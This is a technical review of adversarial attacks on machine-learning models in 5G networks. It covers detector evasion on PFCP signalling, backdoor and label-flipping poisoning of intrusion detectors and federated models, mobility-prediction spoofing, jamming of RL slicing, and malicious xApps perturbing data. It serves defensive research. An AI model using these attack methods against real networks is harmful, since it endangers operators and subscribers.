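On raw values, random search got packets past only two detectors, feature bagging (47.1%) and LODA (5.3%). It had one attempt per packet and the genetic algorithm had up to 100, but the extra attempts can't explain the whole difference. HBOS caught about 1,060 attack packets, and random search got none of them through, so its chance of success per attempt was probably below 0.3%. If that chance was similar for every packet, 100 random attempts would get at most about a quarter of the packets through. The genetic algorithm got 98.4% through, mostly because it used the detector's scores.

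### Why some detectors held up

COPOD, ECOD, PCA and GMM had evasion rates of zero in both conditions, but none would be a good choice for an operator. PCA flagged 31% of normal packets, and GMM flagged 23% or 32%. A threshold low enough to flag that many normal packets is hard to stay below, because even a message that looks fairly ordinary may exceed it.

COPOD and ECOD missed nearly half of the flood before the attacker altered it. Seven of the twelve single detectors caught the same share, 52%, on raw values. This may be because the flood mixes two kinds of message, and one of them, perhaps the heartbeats, looks normal when judged alone. The packets that COPOD and ECOD caught may have stood out in fields that the attacker couldn't change.

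Manca and colleagues conclude that rescaling generally makes detectors more robust because it limits the influence of extreme values. This is plausible for kNN, whose evasion rate fell from 100% to zero. A session identifier can be a very large number, while a flag is only 0 or 1, so without rescaling the identifier dominates the distance between two packets. An attacker who can change the largest fields can then bring a forged message close to normal ones, whereas after rescaling the other fields also affect the distance.

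The same explanation doesn't work for the isolation forest, whose evasion rate fell from 49% to 0.2%. This detector repeatedly splits the data at random points between a field's lowest and highest values, and flags packets that end up alone after few splits. Stretching or shifting a field moves the split points with it, so rescaling should barely affect the decisions. The improvement probably came from something else, such as different detector settings, chance, or the search behaving differently on rescaled numbers. The team used a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. Rescaling didn't help LOF, LODA or INNE.

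Rescaled HBOS caught every flood packet but none of the other 59 attack packets. It looks like the best compromise, with 94.6% of attack packets caught, 3% false alarms and no evasion, because the flood makes up 94.6% of the attack packets. The rescaled isolation forest also caught the whole flood, but it missed every deletion packet and most of the modification packets.

An attacker who wants to delete sessions may not need to evade detection. On raw values, none of the twelve single detectors caught any of the 13 deletion packets. After rescaling, three of them caught all 13 but also flagged between 32% and 67% of normal traffic. With so few packets, these results are rough, but they make sense because a forged deletion request can look just like a real one.

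The evasion rates also mostly reflect the flood, and the paper doesn't break them down by attack. Even if every flood packet gets past these detectors, which judge packets one at a time, a simple count of messages per second would probably reveal the flood.

### Could a real attacker do this?

The attacker in *SAGE-5GC* can inject PFCP messages, see the detector's scores, and compute the same features as the detector. Injecting messages is more realistic than it sounds, but seeing the scores is much less realistic.

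3GPP's *Security procedures for non-service based interfaces* requires operators to protect N4 against eavesdropping, tampering and replay. The standard method is IPsec, which encrypts and authenticates traffic between two points, but an operator may rely on other means, such as physical security. Someone who gets onto an unencrypted link can send commands. Sonaglio, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior tested this with a simulated drone controlled over 5G (*Logical Attacks in 5G Standalone Networks*, 2026). An insider with access to N4 ended the drone's session, and the drone went into failsafe mode.

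A subscriber may also be able to reach N4. A base station wraps each phone's data in a tunnel packet addressed to the UPF. If that data contains another packet addressed to a function inside the core, a badly configured UPF may remove the outer packet and deliver the inner one. Shaik and Jaschek (2025), in *The 5G Titanic*, tried such attacks with ordinary smartphones on four open-source cores and two commercial ones, and found that more than 80% were affected. They worked in a laboratory without custom firewalls and knew the internal addresses in advance. An attacker also needs a session's identifier to tamper with it, but several of the cores assigned identifiers in sequence, so the researchers could work through them in hours.

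Lin and colleagues found that phones could smuggle messages into five of seven open-source cores. Their system of AI agents discovered 84 new vulnerabilities in these cores. Tests on two commercial cores confirmed that both had a more serious flaw, which lets a forged modification message redirect a victim's outgoing data to the attacker. One vendor has fixed it. *Mitigating Nested GTP Attacks* (AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) reports that Kwon and colleagues used a malicious phone to reach SMFs and UPFs in operational 5G networks.

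So an outsider can sometimes send PFCP messages, but none of these studies gave an outsider access to an anomaly detector's scores, which normally go to the operator. With only hard-label feedback (flagged or not flagged), the algorithm could not have ranked candidates 2 and 3 above the others in the invented example, and the search would have been close to random until a candidate went unflagged. Even the alarm is hard for an outsider to observe, because a UPF's reply shows only that it processed the message, not whether a detector flagged it.

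The search could also raise dozens of alarms before the first success, since it makes up to 100 attempts for each packet. An attacker might avoid these alarms by practising on a substitute detector, if packets that evade the substitute also evade the real one. Manca and colleagues did not test whether evasion transfers between detectors.

The third assumption, knowledge of the features, lies between the other two. The detectors use 33 features, and 28 come from PFCP fields defined in the public specification, so an attacker could guess many of them. It would be harder to reproduce how the operator fills in missing values and rescales the rest, since both depend on the training data. The attacker would also need samples of spoofed traffic, because the search draws new values from them.

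No UPF received the altered messages. The search changed feature vectors within limits meant to keep them realistic, and the team acknowledge that they did not turn the results back into complete traffic that could be replayed. The evasion rates therefore show that the detectors' scores are easy to lower by changing a restricted set of fields, but not how many of the altered messages would still work.

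### Rules for a fairer test

*SAGE-5GC* also proposes four guidelines for training a detector and three for evaluating it. The first training guideline is to remove addresses, port numbers and anything else specific to one installation, so that the detector learns behaviour that also applies elsewhere. The other three are to keep only features relevant to the protocol, convert them into stable numbers with missing values filled in, and train on normal traffic alone.

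A core has few SMFs, so a PFCP message from any other address is suspicious, but a detector that leaves out addresses can't detect this. A firewall can check the address instead, although this may not help against smuggled messages. Shaik and Jaschek found that a UPF can replace the phone's address with its own, so the message appears to come from a trusted function.

The guidelines call for evaluation on realistic data, in which attacks are rare and normal test traffic comes from different sessions than the training traffic. They also call for separate results for each type of attack and for tests against an attacker who adapts to the detector. The deletion results show why separate reporting is useful, since they are almost invisible in the overall figures.

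The experiments don't fully follow these guidelines. Attacks make up about 19% of the test packets, far more than in a working network. If only one packet in 10,000 were an attack, rescaled HBOS, with its false-alarm rate of about 3%, would produce more than 300 false alarms for every correct one.

The ensembles also almost certainly learned from labelled attacks. Manca and colleagues trained the ensembles' final classifier on the validation data. Their table lists 1,085 attack packets in that data, of the same five types as in the test, although they write that it contained none. A classifier that separates two groups needs examples of both. Training on attacks would explain how the ensembles caught every deletion packet on raw values when none of the single detectors caught any. Their near-perfect results before the attack are therefore those of an intrusion detector, not an anomaly detector.

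### Related work on the core

*SAGE-5GC* appears to be the only study that directly tests evasion of anomaly detectors on 5G core signalling. *Wild Networks* attacked models that manage the network or interpret radio signals, and earlier work on detecting PFCP attacks assumed attackers who don't adapt.

*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes another dataset, which would allow a useful comparison with packet-by-packet detection. It contains 7,199 labelled flows with 83 features, and its four attacks are all floods of session requests, deletions or modifications. A detector that analyses whole flows could detect the repetition that a packet-by-packet detector misses. To evade it, an attacker would have to slow down or spread out the flood, which would also weaken the attack.

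Monitoring flows would help less against an attack that needs only one message. *5G Puppeteer* (2026) studies malicious core functions that secretly communicate with each other, and argues that anomaly detection on individual functions is too broad to catch attacks of one or a few messages. It suggests much finer monitoring, such as checking when a function uses the processor's encryption instructions and whether a legitimate request explains that use. A malicious function would then have to hide what it does as well as what it sends, although the paper acknowledges that an attacker who knew exactly what the monitor checked could adapt.

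## How can an attacker corrupt a model through the data it learns from?

The amount of corrupted data that a poisoning attack needs varies widely, mostly with the attacker's aim. One intrusion detector kept about 95% accuracy with 40% of its data poisoned, while a backdoor in another classifier worked up to 70% of the time after the attacker had altered one training example in a thousand. Ruining a model's overall accuracy takes enough false examples to outweigh the clean ones, whereas planting a backdoor only takes enough to teach the model a pattern that few clean examples contradict.

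### How poison gets in

Live traffic is the easiest route for an outsider, because a subscriber contributes to it by using the network. *Hierarchical Network Data Analytics Framework for B5G Network Automation* (Jeon and Pack, 2023) states that the NWDAF can retrain its models periodically. An attacker can therefore keep up false behaviour until a new model has learned from it, without knowing when training takes place.

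A poisoned model could spread through the network. Jeon and Pack propose that one central NWDAF train the models and send copies to smaller NWDAFs attached to other core functions. They also suggest using one model for several tasks. For example, a model that predicts a phone's data rate could help balance load and detect abnormal behaviour. This makes the network's analytics faster, but one corrupted model could cause errors in all those tasks.

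Most detectors also need labels, and nobody can label millions of flows by hand. In *A deep learning anomaly detection framework with explainability and robustness*, Nguyen, Bouaziz and colleagues (2023) labelled one of their datasets by where they had captured the traffic, treating traffic from a local network as human and traffic that reached their honeypots as coming from bots. An attacker could exploit such a rule by running a bot on the local network, so that its traffic would be labelled human, or by sending ordinary-looking traffic to a honeypot, which would teach the detector to flag ordinary users. The team did not test either attack.

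In federated learning, a participant can corrupt the model update directly instead of the training data. *Enhanced Open-Source NWDAF for Event-Driven Analytics in 5G Networks* (2026) describes a proposed design in which small NWDAFs inside the core functions train local models and a central NWDAF combines them. An attacker who controlled one of those functions could corrupt the shared model by tampering with the local model trained there.

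### Changing the labels

Two 2023 experiments compared the same three poisoning attacks. Random label swapping exchanges the labels of randomly chosen training examples. Targeted label flipping relabels examples of one class with a label the attacker chooses. The third attack adds synthetic examples from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial data and the other is trained to distinguish it from real data.

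Sandeepa and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the 279 recordings used to train their activity classifier. Both label attacks raised the model's error by a much larger proportion than the synthetic data did. The paper plots these results without listing the values, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The percentages may also overstate how many labels the attack changes. Most of the recordings are of web browsing, so two chosen at random have the same label about two-thirds of the time, and swapping identical labels changes nothing. If the attack swapped labels between random pairs, poisoning 10% of the recordings would involve 28 of them but change only about ten labels. At 100%, the labels would have no connection to the traffic, though the model could still be right most of the time by always predicting "web".

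With targeted flipping at 100%, every recording has the same label, so the model can learn to predict only that label. Its accuracy then equals that class's share of the test set, which would be roughly 80% for web browsing, 12% for video and 9% for interactive use. The attacker's choice of label can therefore matter as much as the number of labels flipped.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the attacks on the Montimage AI Platform, the software behind SPATIAL's anomaly detector. Although it is called an anomaly detector, it learns from labelled examples of both normal and malicious traffic. Its accuracy in detecting infiltration, meaning attacks from inside a network, fell from 97% to about 95% when 40% of the data was poisoned. The two label attacks did much more damage once the poisoning rate reached 50%.

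The majority label explains much of this pattern. Suppose the training data contain 100 similar malicious flows and the attacker relabels 40 of them as normal. A model that learns the most common label for such flows will still call them malicious, because 60 labels are correct. If the attacker relabels 50, the labels are evenly split, and above 50 the model learns to call such flows normal.

This explanation works only if the 40% is a share of one class. The paper defines the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, but targeted flipping relabels only one class. Normal flows make up 77% of the infiltration recordings. If the training set had the same mix, relabelling 40% of the whole set as malicious would give more than half of the normal flows a false label, and the model should then flag much of the normal traffic. It did not, so the team probably calculated the rate differently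 for this attack.

Accuracy may also hide the most important damage, a rise in missed attacks. A fall from 97% to 95% means errors rose from 3% to 5% of flows. If all the extra errors were missed attacks, and 23% of the test flows were malicious, the detector would miss about another 9% of the attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the model, but neither label attack uses any of that knowledge. Both attacks require control over the labels. A dishonest data supplier or an intruder in the labelling system has that control, but a subscriber normally doesn't.

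### When the poison is harmless

The synthetic data did little damage in either experiment, and the reason is almost built into the method. Both teams used CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables of data, which learns to imitate the data it receives. Let P be the distribution of the real data, Q the distribution of the synthetic data, and λ the synthetic share of the training set. The model then learns from the mixture

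(1 − λ)P + λQ

If Q is close to P, the mixture is close to P for any λ. The model trains on more examples of the same kind and learns nearly the same rules, provided the synthetic flows have the same labels as similar real flows would. Nguyen and colleagues found that their synthetic data closely matched the real data, so a small effect was to be expected.

It is doubtful whether this counts as a resilience attack. Sandeepa and colleagues write that the attacker is not trying to make the model less useful. They connect the method with privacy attacks such as membership inference, which reveals whose data was used to train a model but leaves its outputs correct.

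Nguyen and colleagues use the same synthetic data as both an attack and a defence. In one experiment, they present it as poison that the detector withstood. In another, they call it adversarial training and suggest that it made the detector more robust, because accuracy hardly changed. But stable accuracy on ordinary test data shows only that the added data was harmless. To show that it helped, they would have had to attack the retrained model and compare the result with the original model's.

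Sandeepa and colleagues argue that low-impact attacks can be more threatening because they are harder to trace. This describes backdoors well, but it doesn't apply to data that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A GAN could still help an attacker who gave its output false labels or used it to produce far too many examples of one class, but those would be different attacks, with the damage caused by the labels or the imbalance.

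### A backdoor with correct labels

An attacker who can't change labels can still plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies clean-label attacks, in which the attacker contributes only traffic that the victim correctly labels as benign.

The classifiers work on connection records. For each device and destination port, software adds up the connections, packets, bytes and durations over 30 seconds. The attacker can add connections but can't remove or alter existing ones, so they can only raise these totals.

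The attacker starts with a small labelled sample of similar traffic and finds the eight features that best separate malicious from benign examples. They choose values for those features that are unusually high even for malicious traffic, then look for a real malicious example close to those values. They use the consecutive connections that produced that example as the trigger.

Software under the attacker's control then makes the same connections from devices whose traffic counts as benign. The model trains on these benign examples and learns to treat the trigger they contain as a sign of harmless traffic. Later, a bot makes those connections alongside its usual activity, and the model classifies the combination as benign.

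The team tested this on botnet traffic recorded at a university. Against gradient-boosted trees, the model family that includes LightGBM and XGBoost, the trigger worked up to 70% of the time when 0.1% of the training examples were poisoned, and 95% of the time at 1%. The F1 score on clean data fell by less than 0.04 on average.

The attacker didn't need access to the model, because choosing the features with a simple decision tree trained on the attacker's own sample worked at least as well, on average, as querying the victim's model. The poisoned examples were also hard to detect. An isolation forest trained on clean data found them with F1 scores below 0.02.

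The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of features. When an autoencoder produced the features from blocks of 100 connections, the trigger worked only 7% of the time at 1% poisoning and 63% at 10%. The trigger was also much larger, at 50 connections. The autoencoder learns without labels, which may explain why the trigger has less influence on its output.

The attack depends on two demanding assumptions. First, the attacker needs labelled traffic that resembles the victim's. In the experiments, the attacker had 15% of a recording from the victim's own network. Second, the poisoned examples must be labelled benign even though the trigger consists of connections copied from malicious traffic. That is plausible if the operator labels traffic by device, but an operator who uses an existing detector might label the poisoned examples malicious. The model would then learn to recognise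 the trigger instead of ignoring it.

Chathoth and Lee (2025) moved the attack to individual packets in *PCAP-Backdoor*. Their attacker controls a device whose benign traffic goes into the training set and adds bursts of packets that resemble the device's own. The victim collects its malicious examples from trusted sources. The table compares this backdoor with simple label flipping on several kinds of attack against industrial equipment and household devices.

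| Attack to hide | Labels flipped for 100% success | Backdoor's success with 2% of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus flooding (industrial) | 60% | 98% |
| TCP SYN flooding (industrial) | 45% | 82% |
| ICMP flooding (industrial) | 35% | 97% |
| Fuzzing (household) | 15% | 92% |
| Wiretapping (household) | 35% | 95% |
| Mirai botnet (household) | 80% | 39% |

The backdoor needs less poisoned data, but the comparison somewhat favours it. Label flipping had to succeed every time, while the backdoor was allowed to fail occasionally. The backdoor also requires the attacker to send extra packets with every attack, whereas label flipping hides malicious traffic without changing it. Chathoth and Lee attribute the weak Mirai result to a small dataset spread over many devices, each of which contributed few packets. Sending the trigger packets closer together improved the result.

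An attacker who can write feature values directly can succeed with much less poisoned data. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network this way. In one set of tests, on brute-force password attacks, the trigger worked 28% of the time when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, 79% at 0.002%, and every time at 0.005%, which would be 500 flows in a training set of ten million. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97% in tests that poisoned two features at once.

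Timing features, such as the total gap between packets in one direction, made the most effective triggers. A phone's owner can influence these features by delaying packets, but Spelter and colleagues did not show that any traffic could produce the values they used. Their results therefore fit an attacker inside the data pipeline better than a subscriber. Removing the neurons most involved in the backdoor and briefly retraining on clean data cut its success rate to between 1% and 3% in most of these tests, but only to 26% in the 0.005% case.

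### Subscribers who seem to jump across a city

The experiment closest to a working 5G core is *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a study by Lund University and Ericsson. The researchers built a model with the inputs and outputs it would have in the NWDAF. It predicts which base station a phone will connect to and for how long, so that the network can prepare resources there in advance.

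No operator's movement data were available, so the team simulated five days of movement across a real network layout in India. They trained the models on the first four days and tested them on the fifth. A prediction counted as correct only if both the base station and the length of stay were right. With 10,000 simulated subscribers of each type, accuracy was 75% for office workers, 45% for people who moved like taxi drivers, and 38% for people who moved like street vendors.

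The attacker has several devices with copies of the same subscriber identity. In the most effective version of the attack, two of these devices are placed near different base stations and take turns connecting. The network records a single subscriber jumping back and forth, sometimes faster than anyone could travel, without the attacker having to move anything. With 100 of these devices, the office-worker model's accuracy fell from 75% to 40%.

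Groups of five or ten devices with the same identity were less effective because more of them sat idle at any moment. Carrying a set of phones along a street, as an artist once did to create a false traffic jam on Google Maps, had little effect. It slightly improved accuracy for the taxi-like group because the walk was easier to predict than the taxis.

The average fell to 40% because it included the false devices' movements, which were very numerous and which the model predicted badly. Predictions for honest subscribers did not get worse. In the data used to test the defence, 200 devices jumping in pairs produced 142,560 events, more than the 110,811 produced by all 10,000 office workers. Al Atiiq and colleagues therefore classify this as an attack on a deployed model, not as poisoning.

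An attack that feeds false movements to a model could become poisoning if the operator responds by retraining. A sharp fall in accuracy normally suggests that people's movements have changed and that the model needs newer data, but retraining would add the false movements to the training set and may spoil predictions for everyone. If the operator doesn't retrain and the change is genuine, the model becomes steadily less useful.

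The team did not test how much harm retraining would do. The harm might be limited, because the model's inputs include the subscriber's identity and previous locations, which could help it distinguish false devices from genuine ones. But even a model that learned to predict the false devices well would prepare resources for users who don't exist.

The proposed defence is to separate false devices from honest ones before retraining. It uses k-means, an algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. With two groups, k-means separated the false devices from the honest ones. The false devices stayed at each base station for the same length of time, while honest subscribers' stays varied.

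An attacker could vary the length of the stays, though Al Atiiq and colleagues point out that longer stays produce fewer false events. They did not test such an attacker. The data also contained almost as many false events as honest ones, which makes two groups easier to find than if only a few subscribers were false. An operator could add a simpler check for subscribers who cover impossible distances, but this would miss jumps between neighbouring base stations.

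### Poisoning a shared model

In federated learning, the server typically averages the participants' updates. If Δ₁ to Δₙ are the changes that n participants propose to one of the model's parameters, the server computes

new value = old value + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Suppose the parameter controls how strongly a detector treats contact with many servers as suspicious. Four honest participants propose raising it by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. A fifth, malicious participant proposes lowering it by 6.0. The average is (4.0 − 6.0)/5 = −0.4, so the malicious participant alone turns an increase into a decrease.

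An attacker who wants the average of n participants' updates to equal t can send n × t − S, where S is the sum of the honest updates. The attacker can estimate S from the combined models of earlier rounds. But the required update grows with the number of participants. If 99 honest participants propose 1.0 on average, the attacker would have to send −139 to bring the average to −0.4, and an update that large would be easy to notice.

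The server can also combine the updates differently. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes two common alternatives, the median and the trimmed mean. In the example with five participants, the median is 1.0 and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest proposals is 0.97, so both almost eliminate the attacker's influence.

Attackers can respond by designing smaller changes that pass these defences. A participant who flips labels and then trains honestly on the altered data may also produce an update of ordinary size, as *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out, so a limit on large updates may miss it.

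Such an update is hardest to exclude when honest participants disagree, as they might in a mobile network where each sees different traffic. Suppose the honest proposals are −1.2, 0.4, 1.5 and 3.3, with the same average as before and a median of 0.95. Adding a malicious proposal of −1.0, which doesn't stand out, lowers the median to 0.4.

The share of malicious participants strongly affects a backdoor's success. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, trained a federated intrusion detector with between 10 and 500 participants. As a trigger, the malicious participants set one feature to its highest value in some of their examples and labelled those examples benign. The trigger worked about 63% to 65% of the time when 10% of participants were malicious, and at least 96% of the time when 20% were. These rates were similar in small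 and large groups, so an attacker would need about 50 participants in a group of 500 to do what two could do in a group of 20.

Some of this success may not come from the backdoor. In another of Merzouk's tests, which used a different trigger feature, 64% of malicious examples evaded detection even when the model had not been poisoned. Changing the feature was often enough by itself, which is evasion rather than poisoning. Measuring the effect of poisoning therefore requires subtracting the same trigger's success rate on a clean model. Poisoning was also visible in overall accuracy, which fell by about four to six percentage points when 40% of the participants were malicious.

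Later studies have tested label flipping on federated intrusion detection. In *WeiDetect* (2025), 15% of participants flipped labels, and the server scored each participant's model on its own validation data and excluded suspicious models. With 10% of samples poisoned, the detector had an F1 score of 95.9% on a widely used intrusion dataset. If the 10% refers to the malicious participants' own samples, the attack was mild, since only 1.5% of all labels would be false if every participant held the same amount of data.

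A dishonest participant has far more influence in a group of three than in a larger one. *BRFID* (2026) models an insider, or a participant compromised through a supplier, who labels attack traffic as benign. Each participant contributes 100 decision trees to a shared random forest, so 100 of the 300 trees are corrupted. If the forest decides by simple majority and all the corrupted trees vote "benign", malicious traffic passes when at least 51 of the 200 honest trees also vote "benign". Without the attacker's trees, it would take 101. The attack would therefore matter most for malicious traffic that the honest trees already often misclassify.

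Federated learning without a central server is also vulnerable to corrupted training data. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) studies anomaly detection in a network of vehicles that share models with each other. When the 70 participants with the most accurate models flipped all their labels, average accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing. The damage also spread over several links to participants the attacker had not compromised. The experiment assumed that the attacker knew which participants had the best models, which a real attacker might not be able to find out.

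Federated models other than intrusion detectors can also be poisoned. In *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) poisoned a model that decides when radio cells should sleep to save energy. The attack lowered both data throughput and energy efficiency.

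## How are the models that steer the radio network attacked?

Models in the radio access network choose settings for base stations, so an attacker who misleads a model can slow down or cut off users' connections. The attacker can transmit radio signals that distort what the base station measures, or alter the measurements once they reach the controller. Radio attacks need only a nearby transmitter, but they don't give the attacker exact control over the model's input, as an application inside the controller does. In one experiment, such an application reduced a model's accuracy from 98% to zero.

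### The control loop

Base stations constantly measure signal quality, data rates and transmission errors. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Telemetry to Intelligence* how base stations send these measurements to the near-real-time RIC over a link called E2. The xApps there combine the measurements with policies from the slower controller and send their decisions back over E2. The base station then changes its settings, all within a second.

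Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, timed this loop on a test network. With four measurements as input, the loop took 56 milliseconds, of which getting the measurements from the base station took 52 and running the model took about two. With spectrograms, which are images of a signal's strength by time and frequency, the loop took 546 milliseconds, mostly because it had to move and process much more data.

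A wrong decision in this loop has different consequences from a wrong label. If a traffic classifier mistakes a video for web browsing, its next input is usually unaffected. If an xApp gives a phone too little capacity, the next measurements come from a slower connection. In symbols,

action = π(s + δ), next state = P(s, action)

where s is the true state of the network, δ is the attacker's change to the measurements, π is the model's decision rule and P is the network's response. The attacker changes only what the model sees, but the network then really changes, and the next decision starts from there. The model may notice the slow connection and correct its mistake. But the slow connection may also make applications send less, so that the phone appears to need less capacity.

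The network's response also determines the reward in reinforcement learning, which Kirana and colleagues call the preferred method for O-RAN. An attacker who disturbs the network can therefore corrupt a model that keeps learning after it is deployed.

### Misleading a receiver from a distance

The white-box attack by Usama and colleagues in 2020 left out the radio path. They added their changes directly to the samples that the modulation classifier received. A real attacker transmits from somewhere else, and the signal changes on the way. The receiver gets

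y = h₁s + h₂a + n

where s is the legitimate signal, a is the attacker's transmission and n is noise. The factors h₁ and h₂ describe how each path weakens the signal and shifts its phase, meaning its position in the wave's cycle. To make a particular change p arrive at the receiver, the attacker has to send p/h₂, which requires knowing h₂ at that moment.

If the two features of the classifier used earlier to explain FGSM are treated as the two components of a radio sample, the example shows how much this matters. The change (−0.15, +0.15) lowered the score from 0.7 to −0.35 and flipped the decision. If the change arrives at half strength, the score falls only to 0.175 and the decision does not flip. If the path shifts the phase by a quarter of a cycle, the change arrives as (−0.15, −0.15) and the score is 0.55. A shift of half a cycle reverses the change and raises the score to 1.75. An attacker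 can compensate for a weak path by transmitting with more power, but more power does not correct for an unknown phase.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) describes other obstacles to an attack. The attacker picks up signals at a different location from the receiver, so a substitute model has to learn from different inputs than the target model. The attacker also can't see the target model's output, which stays inside the network. The paper does not measure how much each obstacle weakens an attack.

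In one simulation, a 5G base station shares a band with radar and may transmit only when a classifier finds the channel idle. The attacker listens for the acknowledgements that follow successful transmissions and trains a substitute model to predict them. The attacker then transmits during the short sensing period, so that an idle channel looks busy and the base station stays silent. The attack only has to add power at the receiver, so the radio path should matter much less than it does for attacks that must deliver an exact pattern.

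The attack also uses energy efficiently. In an example from Sagduyu and colleagues, each data transmission lasts nine times as long as the short period before it. An attacker with enough energy to jam 20% of the data transmissions would cut throughput by about 19% by doing so. With the same energy, the attacker could instead jam every short period and reduce throughput to zero.

In another simulation, the attacker imitated a phone to get past a classifier that recognises phones by their radio signals. The imitation succeeded 61% of the time when the phone's signal had half the noise's power, and 90% when it had twice the noise's power. However, the classifier had learned only to tell the phone's signals from random noise. The team didn't try the harder test of telling one phone from another.

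### Jamming a slice

An attacker can also disrupt transmissions to corrupt the feedback a model learns from. *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) simulates a base station that uses reinforcement learning to divide 11 resource blocks (units of radio capacity) among requests from 30 phones. The base station earns a reward for each request it serves and nothing for a jammed request.

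The attacker can't see the base station's model. They observe which blocks are free and listen for the short messages that phones send when a transmission fails. A second reinforcement-learning model uses this information to choose which blocks to jam.

The base station keeps an estimate Q of how valuable each action a is in each state s, and updates it after every reward r:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

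Here s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate and γ is the weight given to future rewards. Suppose an action normally earns 3, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0. Each jammed attempt earns 0 and multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so after 11 attempts the estimate is 0.94, and the base station chooses an alternative worth 1 instead. When the jamming stops, it is unlikely to try the better action again unless it sometimes experiments.

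Shi and colleagues ran the attack for 10,000 time slots and measured how long the average reward took to return to its normal level of 3.03. The table shows the results when the attacker could jam up to five blocks at once. The last column gives the calculated total loss if the base station had performed normally as soon as the jamming stopped.

| How the attacker chose blocks | Recovery time (slots) | Largest loss of average reward | Total loss | Total loss with instant recovery |
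|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2,038 | 2.71 | 1,410 | 1,357 |
| Most damage in the current slot | 1,365 | 1.77 | 889 | 886 |
| At random | 1,202 | 2.27 | 1,141 | 1,137 |

The calculated losses are large because the team averaged the reward over the previous 1,000 slots. Even if the base station recovers instantly, that average takes 1,000 slots to recover fully, so the total loss is about 500 times the largest loss. The measured losses are barely higher, which suggests that the corrupted learning did little lasting damage. A slot lasts 0.23 milliseconds, so the longest recovery in the table took less than half a second. During the attack, the base station learned to work around the attacker who always sought the greatest immediate damage.

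*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) adapts this attack to measure broken service guarantees. A service-level agreement sets the performance the operator promises for each slice, which is a reserved share of capacity. The simulated base station has 11 resource blocks and three slices.

| Slice | Blocks per request | Chance of a request in each slot | Requests that must succeed |
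|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile broadband | 5 | 60% | 85% |
| Urgent, highly reliable messages | 3 | 40% | 95% |
| Large numbers of simple devices | 1 | 30% | 80% |

The agreement also requires an average data rate of at least 80% of the slice's nominal rate. The base station checks both conditions over the last 20 slots and loses two points of reward for every slice that fails. The attacker can jam up to five blocks.

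Without jamming, violations were rare. Under attack, they became much more common in the two smaller slices but hardly increased in the broadband slice. Five blocks are enough to jam either the broadband slice, which averages 0.6 requests per slot, or both smaller slices, which together average 0.7, so the attacker disrupts more requests by targeting the smaller two. The urgent slice also makes only about eight requests in 20 slots, so a single failure lowers its success rate to 87.5% and breaks its agreement. The broadband slice makes about 12 and can lose one without a violation.

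After the jamming stopped, broadband recovered first, and the base station's reward eventually returned to the level of a model that had never been attacked. The paper plots the violation rates and recovery times but doesn't list their values.

This setup is a poor test of the model's own weakness. The three slices together never need more than nine of the 11 blocks, so the base station can serve every request without choosing between them. Most of the harm must therefore come directly from the jamming, which would also affect a base station with fixed rules. The attacker doesn't need a trained model either, since constantly jamming the two smaller slices takes only four blocks. Comparing the model with a fixed-rule base station, in a network with too few blocks for everyone, would show how much harm the learning adds.

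### A malicious xApp that alters shared data

An xApp can change a model's input much more precisely than a transmitter can, because it can read from and write to the controller's shared database. *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) used this access to mislead an interference classifier in a simulated network. Chiejina and colleagues repeated the attack in a laboratory with a working controller and a base station, phone and jammer that transmitted real radio signals.

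The legitimate xApp checks the phone's signal for interference. If it finds none, the base station tells the phone to use the fastest encoding available. If it finds interference, the base station adapts the encoding to the conditions, which lowers the speed but prevents many errors. One version of the xApp's model classifies spectrograms, and the other uses 15 successive sets of four measurements: signal quality, data rate, error rate and the encoding in use.

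The malicious xApp has access to the model's internals. It alters the newest record in the database with FGSM or its multi-step version, Projected Gradient Descent, so that a jammed signal looks clean. When it could change each input value by up to 0.1, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 0% on spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% on measurements.

The 0% accuracy means that either the test covered only jammed signals or the attack also made clean signals look jammed. If the attack had just made every signal look clean, the model would still have been right about the signals that really were clean. Even when the changes were limited to 0.03, a person could see them in the spectrograms.

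To measure the effect on the network, the team had the phone send data for 180 seconds and turned on the jammer halfway through. Because the model missed the interference, the base station didn't adapt the encoding. Errors rose and throughput clearly fell, but the paper shows this only in graphs and gives no average loss. FGSM did slightly more damage than five-step Projected Gradient Descent, which is normally stronger. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to the extra time Projected Gradient Descent takes to alter the newest record.

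This attack needed a jammer as well as a malicious xApp, because classifying a clean signal as clean does no harm. But the attacker may not have needed to know the model. An xApp with write access could replace the latest record with an old one from a time without jamming, without computing any gradients.

False data can also come from a base station. Tashman and Cherkaoui cite work by Aizikovich and colleagues on networks shared by several operators. In that work, a malicious cell gained an unfair share of the resource blocks by misreporting its performance to an xApp that steers traffic.

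### Backdoors in reinforcement-learning xApps

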